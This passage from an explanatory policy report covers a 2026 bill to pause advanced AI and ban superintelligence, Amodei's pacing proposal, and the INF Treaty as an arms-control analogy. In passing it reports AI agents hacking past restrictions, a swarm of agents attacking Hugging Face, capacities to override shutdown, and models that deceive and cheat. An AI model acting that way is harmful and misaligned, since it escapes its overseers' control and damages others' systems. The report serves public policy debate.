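The danger also depends on where people use a system. A model that has little power on an isolated computer could have a great deal if it ran a government's communications. A product could therefore be legal when a company released it and fall under the definition five years later, unchanged, because society had come to depend on it.

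Regulators license nuclear reactors without first causing a meltdown. They rely on calculations, component tests and wide safety margins, and a department of AI could do the same. But nuclear engineers can use well-tested physics to predict how a reactor will behave when parts of it fail, and AI developers have no comparable theory of their models. The department would therefore need much wider margins, and would probably prohibit some harmless systems.

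### The six precursor traits

The published bill deals with part of this problem by banning systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, as well as superintelligence itself. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. According to Roll Call, they include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the six, even for a company's internal use.

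Such abilities are at least easier to test for than the power to disempower humanity. An evaluator can give a model a locked computer and see whether it breaks in. But the list may cover many more systems than the definitions do. Any chatbot that can play a bluffing game or write a convincing fraudulent email can deceive humans in some sense. The bill also bans possession, and anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. Read literally, the bill could make it a crime to keep such a model on a home computer.

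Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' existing AI. The first trait on the bill's list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of" AI research and development. When Sanders and Casar published the text, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait.

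Schlangen also cited METR, which estimated in early November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen acknowledged that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but thought the word "automate" was less open to dispute.

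In the bill, automating "the process" of research could mean doing all of it without people, a much higher bar than writing code and running experiments for human researchers. A court that reads criminal laws narrowly might decide that the ban doesn't cover today's models. The sponsors' press release would make that argument harder, though, and the narrow reading would not exempt models covered because of hacking.

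Schlangen's broader complaint is that the bill punishes what systems could do rather than the harm they have done. That objection is less persuasive, because the law already bans some things for the harm they could do. Possessing a chemical weapon is a crime even if nobody has used it. The harder problem is that, unlike a chemical weapon, a model that can find a way into a computer has an ordinary use, because it can also help the computer's owner secure it.

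### The pause and the Department of Artificial Intelligence

The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law. According to Stan, it would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. By the usual formula, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the bill's threshold. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about twice the threshold by outside estimates. The pause would therefore cover all the leading companies and many smaller ones. Casar stressed that it would not stop all work on AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

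It would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The department would have cabinet rank, like the departments of defense and agriculture, and a board of outside experts would advise it on scientific and technical matters. Its work would follow a model from start to finish:

- Companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before development.
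- Officials would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities. They would supervise the removal of any they found, such as a capacity to override shutdown commands or carry out unauthorized cyberattacks.
- Companies would need the department's final approval before they released a system to the public.
- If someone built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction.

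Monitoring at every stage would have covered the July agents. Destroying a model would be less certain to work, because officials would have to find and delete every copy of its files, and they could not do that if someone had published or stolen them.

The main objection to the pause is that it has no time limit. Setting up a federal agency can take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A new department would also have to write technical rules, take public comments on them and probably defend them in court. Some federal agencies always have vacancies, so people could disagree about whether the department was "fully staffed".

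A president could also exploit the condition for ending the pause. One who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who opposed regulation could end it within months by filling the department with like-minded officials and approving a few undemanding rules. Congress could guard against both by setting a deadline and a minimum standard for the rules.

Sanders rejects gentler measures because, he says, companies have admitted they are losing control of the technology. "When you are racing towards a cliff," he said in a statement quoted by Stan, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes." If he is right about the danger, that is a good argument for starting the pause at once, but it doesn't explain how to end it. An open-ended pause has one practical advantage over a fixed one, which is that companies could not wait for it to expire and would have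 a reason to help the department start work.

### Penalties

A company that broke the rules or tried to get around them would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty," which, according to MeriTalk, means forced dissolution and the loss of its charter. American companies normally get their charters from a state, often Delaware, so requiring a federal charter would give the federal government a more direct way to shut them down.

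Under the bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Helping a foreign terrorist power with a weapons program also carries up to 20 years, but making an atomic weapon without authority carries at least 25.

The penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which Schlangen lists among the bill's problems. A person acts recklessly when they know of a serious risk and ignore it. This could cover many people in AI development, because companies often learn what a model can do only after training it. An engineer who suspected that a new model might be good at hacking, and trained it anyway, could be prosecuted. But a law limited to intentional violations would be almost useless. No company would admit that it set out to build a system able to overthrow humanity,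 and the danger Sanders describes comes from companies that take the risk without wanting the result.

### The clause on other countries

The bill would make it US policy to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world. The government would pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department to negotiate the agreements.

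The clause is narrower than Sanders's appeal to Trump and Xi because the international agreements described in the bill concern only superintelligence, not a pause. American companies would have to stop developing advanced AI immediately, but the government would not have to seek the same pause from China.

Congress also has limited power to make a president negotiate. It can declare a policy and require officials to work on it, but the president decides whether to open talks and what to offer. Congress has more power over exports, because the Constitution lets it regulate foreign trade. It could ban the sale of advanced chips to a country that was trying to build superintelligence, regardless of the president's view of a treaty. Export controls might slow that country's program, but they could also make its government less willing to sign an agreement.

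Casar acknowledged that some critics in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, partly because they fear China would overtake the United States. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry." This is a good argument against self-regulation, but it does not answer the critics, since a company could accept strict rules and still object that its Chinese competitors would not have to follow them.

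Sanders told Cappelletti that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require cooperation with China, as arms control required Reagan to deal with Gorbachev. If he is right, the bill cannot achieve its purpose on its own. It could still reduce the risk from American companies, which have the most capable models, and it would show that the United States is willing to accept the limits it asks of others.

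### Supporters and critics

Several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Some people close to the technology thus take the danger as seriously as Sanders does, though a few endorsements are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

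Some organizations that share Sanders's concern would not go as far. Brendan Steinhauser, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach." A week earlier, his group had signed a letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). The other signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute. They asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits of AI models, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws, but not for a pause or a ban. They described these measures as a minimum, so a group could sign the letter and also support Sanders's bill, but these were the measures the wider coalition could agree on.

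Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation, responded to the announcement by calling a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF 2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar's assurance that the bill would leave much AI work alone only partly answers Castro, who was talking about the more capable systems that the pause would delay. How much harm that delay would do depends on how much researchers could still achieve with existing models, and neither man offered an estimate.

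### Other federal AI bills

Cappelletti wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but it also had a role in elections. On the day the text came out, Sanders said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now," according to Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Other Democrats were already offering alternatives. By 9 October, the party, which hoped to win both chambers in November, had "a plethora" of ideas, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill before the new Congress met.

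*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) identified three serious bills on frontier AI, not including the Sanders–Casar bill. All three would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. The least demanding, the FRONTIER Act, began in July as H.R. 9925, a bipartisan bill on audits and incident reports meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but still sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as the Sanders–Casar bill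 would after its pause. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which is closer to pacing development than pausing it, though most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. All three bills would let companies keep developing AI while the regulator got ready, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would make them stop until it was ready.

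Casar has since suggested a smaller measure. In early November he called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. S. 5493 uses the term only once and does not define it. In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. Such a bill would drop the new department and the broad comparison with human ability, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much of the research an AI may do before the law counts it as improving itself.

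## The appeal of September 2026 and the company leaders' proposal to slow down

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, five days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of much the same thing in a post on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the post had 104 million views by the next day. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of readers was much smaller.

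Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger's reply made it hard for Anthropic to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled departing employee.

The resignation quickly drew a reaction in Congress. By 11 September, less than eight weeks before the midterm elections, members were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

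Other insiders had called for a change of speed before Coxon did. By late summer, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had signed the open letter that began circulating in July, which asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support. The companies had therefore endorsed pacing before Coxon resigned, but neither had said what it would do about it.

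### Saturday 12 September

Amodei published his essay, about 3,800 words long, at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Berkowitz recorded when other company leaders responded. An hour later Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and its AI business, quoted the essay on X and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier." The last to respond, at 7 p.m., was Google DeepMind's co-founder and chair, Demis Hassabis, who is also a Nobel laureate. He agreed with Amodei's general direction but said "the details need working through."

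Within nine hours, leaders of four competing developers had backed a slowdown. Meta, one of the three companies Sanders had written to in August, was not among the four. Berkowitz found Musk's support the most surprising, because Musk had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls to slow down. But Musk had taken a similar position in 2023, when he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk also repeated his view that artificial general intelligence is a greater danger to humanity than nuclear weapons.

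Musk and Hassabis agreed with the essay, but neither promised anything specific that day. Altman went further, calling Amodei's plan for outside evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would adopt it too. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he would welcome federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not have to wait for them. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Altman also said a deal on AI could earn Trump and Xi a Nobel Peace Prize, which Trump has long wanted.

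### What Amodei proposed

In January 2026 Amodei had considered it impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, as Puel (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that other companies, including his own, had had similar but less severe incidents.

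Under his plan, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He set out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

The first step is to put evaluators inside the companies. Staff from an outside organization such as METR would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

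Such evaluators might well have helped at OpenAI, where an outsider who saw the alarm of 27 June could have reported it even after the staff let the test continue. But Amodei described the evaluators' role as verifying, reporting and assessing, which does not include a regulator's power to stop a training run.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress." They would need their governments' help, partly because of antitrust law. When competitors agree to delay their products, a court may treat them as a cartel, even if their motive is safety.

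The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei listed possible agreements in order of difficulty:

- The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons.
- A harder one would require tests before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
- Harder still would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

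He argued that a country would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" by slowing its progress from extremely fast to only somewhat fast, and compared this limit to Cold War caps on missiles.

### Why China's position limits the slowdown

Amodei argued that democracies should not slow down on their own by more than American companies' lead over China. If they did, he wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create "significant national security risk."

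Some simple arithmetic shows what this allows. Suppose American companies lead by L months and slow to a fraction r of their current speed, while Chinese companies continue as before. China catches up after

L ÷ (1 − r) months.

If the American lead were a hypothetical eight months, China would catch up in eight months if the Americans stopped completely, in 16 if they worked at half speed, and in 32 if they worked at three-quarters speed. In each case, the Americans would have lost eight months of progress by then. A slowdown in the United States alone, whether a pause or pacing, can therefore delay American progress by no more than the length of the lead before China catches up.

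Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones. The United States could not safely take that long unless Chinese companies also slowed down, which they might do if they had fewer new American models to learn from.

Amodei's answer was to lengthen the US lead over China. He asked Washington not to allow sales of powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes him as expecting the lead to widen significantly over the next three to five years if the United States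 did this well.

These measures could undermine his third step. As Chinese critics immediately pointed out, he was asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold back its AI industry. Washington could use export controls as leverage if it were willing to relax them in return for a speed limit. But in his follow-up essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted the United States to pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls." China would then have to accept limits on its AI without getting the chips it wants.

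### How much slower?

Amodei gave figures for the slowdown in the November essay, but not in September. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. The company is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei suggested that legislation require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*.

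These delays are short compared with the year or two he had hoped for. Twenty-six 14-day waits would make a year, and Anthropic's researchers can keep working with older models during each one. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and a first small step. Still, Anthropic has made a sacrifice that its competitors have not matched, and the six-week delay does interrupt work that Sanders wants to stop.

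### Sanders's reply and its three appearances

Hindustan Times reported Sanders's response to Amodei on 13 September, less than 16 hours after Amodei's essay appeared. In this first version of his appeal, Sanders urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a halt at their coming summit and dismissed the company leaders' slowdown as "not enough," according to a Hindi report the same day by the Indian news outlet Jagran (2026). Its headline describes a vehicle heading into a chasm and needing its brakes, the same image Sanders used about his bill later that month.

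A second version of the appeal, aimed at Trump's pride in his negotiating skill, was in the American press by the morning of 14 September. *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, quoted the appeal's comparison with Reagan and Gorbachev. The same day, TMZ's *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on A.I. Superintelligence* (2026) reported to celebrity news readers the demand that the United States and China slow down together.

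The third appearance was a Substack note of about 90 words on 20 September, four days before the summit. Sanders wrote that Trump "now has the opportunity to make 'the deal of the century'" and must negotiate "a comprehensive treaty" with Xi to establish "a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on super intelligence." His stated aim was to prevent AI "from acting independently of human control."

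### What Sanders left open

The note names two governments, a type of agreement, two measures and a purpose, but contains almost nothing else a negotiator would need.

Sanders didn't say how long the pause should last or what conditions would end it. Six months would barely be long enough to set up an inspection body, while an open-ended pause might amount to a ban on anything better than today's models. He also didn't explain who could end the pause. Either government could restart the race if each could decide for itself, but requiring both to agree would let either one hold back the other's companies indefinitely.

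He also set no threshold for "advanced AI." The 10²⁵ operations in his bill would be an obvious starting point, but that limit could stop an American company while letting a more efficient Chinese one keep working. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the bill's threshold, yet V3 rivaled leading American models on many tests.

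The appeal also leaves out verification, although each government would want to know how it could catch the other cheating before it told its own companies to stop. It doesn't address other countries either. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, Mistral is based in France, and American companies are building data centers in the Persian Gulf. A treaty between the United States and China could bind their companies everywhere or only within their borders. If it applied only within their borders, companies could move their training abroad.

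Leaders often agree on an aim before their officials settle the terms, so Sanders's 90-word appeal did not need the detail of a draft treaty. But he first made it less than two weeks before the summit, and it left out the hardest terms. At most, Trump and Xi could have agreed at the summit to begin negotiating.

### Pacing, pause and ban compared

In the table, the entries for the pause and the ban use the terms of Sanders's bill where he left the treaty's terms open.

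| | Amodei's pacing | Sanders's pause | Sanders's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stops** | No work stops altogether. Models improve more slowly, with a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. | Development of advanced AI. The bill sets the line at 10²⁵ operations. | Building or deploying superintelligence. The bill also bans systems with precursor traits. |
| **For how long** | No fixed period. If China does not join, the total delay must not exceed the American lead. | The treaty's pause has no stated length. The bill's lasts until a new department is staffed and has set rules. | Permanently. |
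| **Who enforces it** | Companies at first, with evaluators inside them; later, governments. | The appeal names nobody. In the bill, the Department of Artificial Intelligence. | The appeal names nobody. In the bill, the same department, backed by prison sentences. |
| **What is asked of China** | To ban some dangerous uses, then test models before release, then accept a speed limit. | To stop at the same time, under a treaty. | To accept the same ban, under a treaty. |

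Amodei's plan can begin without China, and part of it already has. Sanders's treaty needs China's agreement, although his bill would impose the pause and the ban on American companies in the meantime. The ban could also be combined with a slowdown, because companies could develop ordinary frontier models slowly and still be forbidden to build superintelligence.

### Why Sanders wanted more than pacing

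Sanders's main reason is in his car metaphor, in which a driver who slows down on the way to a cliff still goes over it, only later. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, independently made a similar comparison. He imagined driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and described Amodei's September plan as slowing to 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he now thought 85 was more accurate. He supposed that six more generations of Anthropic's models might follow once self-improvement took off, in which case a 14-day wait for each would total just 12 weeks.

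In the metaphor, a car is heading for a cliff and the driver cannot steer. Amodei thinks the driver can steer, because the danger depends on how carefully companies build AI. If he is right, slowing down would give companies a better chance of avoiding the danger, even without stopping development.

Sanders also objects to who would be in control. On 3 September he had rejected leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs," as Axios quoted him, and Amodei's first step lets the companies set their own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also questioned self-regulation and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. That is a good reason not to let the companies set the limits, though it doesn't show that Amodei is insincere,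 and he did ask governments to impose evaluators on his competitors.

Sanders also thought action by American companies could not be enough because, as he wrote in his essay on the pause, an AI that escaped human control would be "humanity's problem." Amodei largely agreed, but he treated an agreement with China as the last and hardest step, while Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to start with it.

### The case for pacing over a halt

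Amodei argued that time is most valuable when researchers have something to study. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because learning to control powerful AI from that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn far more from them. This is a better argument for slowing down now than for pacing in particular, since researchers could study the same models during a pause. It favors pacing only if the next dangerous behavior will appear in models somewhat more capable than today's. In that case, small, carefully supervised steps would reveal problems that a pause would only postpone.

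A halt would also delay the benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If his forecast is even partly right, each year of delay would lead to many avoidable deaths, and supporters of a pause have to show that it would prevent something worse.

Pacing may also be easier than a halt for two rivals to accept. If one government secretly breaks the agreement, the other is likely to lose ground more gradually than if it had stopped, and has longer to discover the cheating. If companies kept buying chips during a halt, their first training runs afterwards could be much larger than any before, and the resulting jump in ability could be more dangerous than steady progress. A treaty could prevent this by limiting chips as well, but it would be harder to agree on.

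Pacing has its own practical weakness, because it requires measuring how fast AI is improving, and there is no agreed way to do that. Each side could claim that its own progress was only "somewhat fast." A halt is easier to define, since governments can forbid training above a certain amount of compute.

In the November essay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." But in early December he said he would support a verifiable global pause that included China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. That brings him close to the treaty Sanders wants, if someone can supply the verification Sanders left out. He remains firmly opposed to the bill, which would stop American companies first.

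Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, defends the opposite order. He argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the United States should pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused and was determined to race, American companies should resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. That fallback is close to Amodei's pacing. The two men disagree most about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, and careful export controls might gain that much time. Lifland expects to need many years, far more than the American lead could provide, which would make a deal with China indispensable.

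## The comparison with nuclear arms control

Since May, Sanders has argued that Trump and Xi can do for AI what US President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev did for nuclear weapons in the 1980s. Reagan and Gorbachev completed only one treaty that reduced those weapons, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The comparison therefore depends largely on how they reached that treaty, what it required and how long it lasted.

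### How Reagan and Gorbachev reached a treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit targets across Western Europe. NATO responded in 1979 by offering talks while planning to station 572 American missiles in Europe from December 1983. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, and the two sides held no talks on these missiles in 1984, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power.

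In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials treated the idea as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2016), a research group at George Washington University. That September Gorbachev asked Reagan for "a quick one-on-one meeting," and they met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October.

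*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, eds., 2006) contains the American and Soviet records of the meeting. American officials had expected at best to haggle over whether each side should keep 5,500 or 6,400 ballistic missile warheads. Instead, Gorbachev offered to halve long-range weapons, and the two leaders repeatedly discussed eliminating nuclear weapons altogether. They also agreed to cut intermediate-range missiles to 100 warheads each, with none in Europe.

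The meeting failed over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Gorbachev feared that the United States would use it to put weapons in space and strike first. Reagan offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the American negotiators that their plan required "an exceptional level of trust" and that the Soviets could not accept it.

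Gorbachev had made every part of the Reykjavik package depend on the rest. In February 1987 he dropped that condition and offered a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles. In July he agreed to eliminate shorter-range missiles as well. He and Reagan signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, eight years after NATO's decision.

### What the treaty required

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It did not restrict missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The treaty lists the existing missiles by type and specifies how to destroy them. For example, workers had to cut the body of an American cruise missile in half lengthwise. Each government could remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles, so the treaty did not eliminate the warheads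 themselves.

The two governments gave each other the number and location of their missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the figures and watched the missiles and launchers being destroyed. For 13 years each side could also make short-notice inspections. It was allowed 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of a factory in Magna, Utah, around the clock, and Americans could do the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometers east of Moscow.

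The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May 1988, less than six months after the signing. The vote was 93 to 5, as the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* reported, even though Republicans and the Democratic majority leader had fought over how future presidents could interpret the text. By the 1 June 1991 deadline, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

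The inspections ended in 2001, but the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia, which had taken over the Soviet Union's obligations, of testing a banned cruise missile. Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. Neither government then made a serious effort to save it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019, after the six months' notice the treaty required. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) gives Russia's deployment of the missile as the official reason. Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

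Sanders is thus asking for a new treaty from the president who ended the one Sanders cites as a model. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that the old approach to arms control is unlikely to work now that China is becoming a third major nuclear power.

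### What carries over to AI

The INF Treaty shows that rivals can reach an agreement without trusting each other. At Reykjavik, Arbatov objected to a plan that required the Soviet Union to trust American intentions. The treaty that followed 14 months later let each side check what the other did. Trump and Xi would not have to believe each other's promises about AI if each could detect cheating early enough to respond.

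Leaders can also move faster than their bureaucracies. Just before Reykjavik, an American official predicted that Gorbachev would be "coy," but he was preparing major concessions. Trump also likes to negotiate personally and could surprise his officials. But Reagan and Gorbachev already shared the aim of abolishing nuclear weapons, whereas Trump had dismissed a slowdown in AI ten days before he met Xi. Even with that shared aim, the American military resisted afterwards with huge estimates of the cost of replacing the missiles.

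The treaty also set a precedent for intrusive inspection. Earlier nuclear agreements between the two countries had relied almost entirely on satellites and other intelligence. The Soviet Union was one of the most secretive states in the world, yet it let Americans watch a missile factory for years, so China's secrecy does not by itself rule out inspections of data centers.

However, Sanders's request resembles the failures in this history more than the successes. He wants a pause and a ban in one treaty, while Reagan and Gorbachev succeeded only after they agreed to deal with one type of missile separately. The closest equivalent today might be the easiest agreement on Amodei's list, a ban on using AI for purposes such as producing biological weapons. It would not address most of what worries Sanders, but it could give the two governments practice in checking each other's compliance.

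### Did the Soviet Union agree because it was losing?

Chris McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia in Trump's first administration and on AI policy towards China under Biden, thinks bargaining position matters most. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he argues that the two superpowers limited important weapons only when they were roughly equal or when one had concluded that it could not win. The INF Treaty is an example of the second case. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, while the United States destroyed 846 and kept its lead in missiles launched from ships and aircraft. McGuire writes that Gorbachev accepted these terms because his country could not afford to continue the arms race.

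McGuire estimates that China is six months to a year behind the United States in AI and says it still believes it can take the lead. He thinks a treaty that froze the race now would be unprecedented, because China would have to accept second place and the United States would have to stop pulling ahead. He recommends that Washington convince China that it cannot catch up before negotiating.

His account fits the missile numbers, but the Reykjavik records suggest that weakness was only part of Gorbachev's motive. Gorbachev repeatedly told his own advisers that he wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons. His scientists had also told him that the Soviet Union could defeat Reagan's shield cheaply with decoys and extra warheads.

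The Baruch Plan of 1946 also shows how McGuire's strategy could fail. The United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, offered to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study in which Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Chinese leaders who thought they were losing might likewise work harder to catch up.

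McGuire's historical rule also concerns weapons that give their owner an advantage. People decide when to fire a missile, but a superintelligence outside human control could be as dangerous to the country that built it as to its rival. If Trump and Xi both believed that, neither would expect to gain by winning the race, and China would not need to feel beaten before it agreed. If either leader thought his own country could control the system, the advantage would look enormous to him and McGuire's rule would apply. Sanders's comparison therefore works only if both leaders share his view of the danger.

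### How AI differs from missiles

An SS-20 missile was more than 16 meters long and needed a factory, a launcher and a crew. The INF negotiators could therefore agree to count missiles and have inspectors watch each one being destroyed. An AI model is a set of files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a disk the size of a paperback, and anyone who has it can copy it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) draws a similar contrast between nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex equipment, and AI models, which spread cheaply once their parameters are public. Inspectors therefore could not count models as they counted missiles. The chips used for training are easier to count, so most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with them.

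Reagan and Gorbachev were also bargaining over their governments' own property, and few people outside the armed forces and the weapons industry used intermediate-range missiles. Private companies own most leading AI models and compete to sell access to customers, who use them for programming, research and office work. A pause would hurt these companies and their customers, many of whom can lobby the governments that would have to enforce it. Inspections could also expose commercial secrets.

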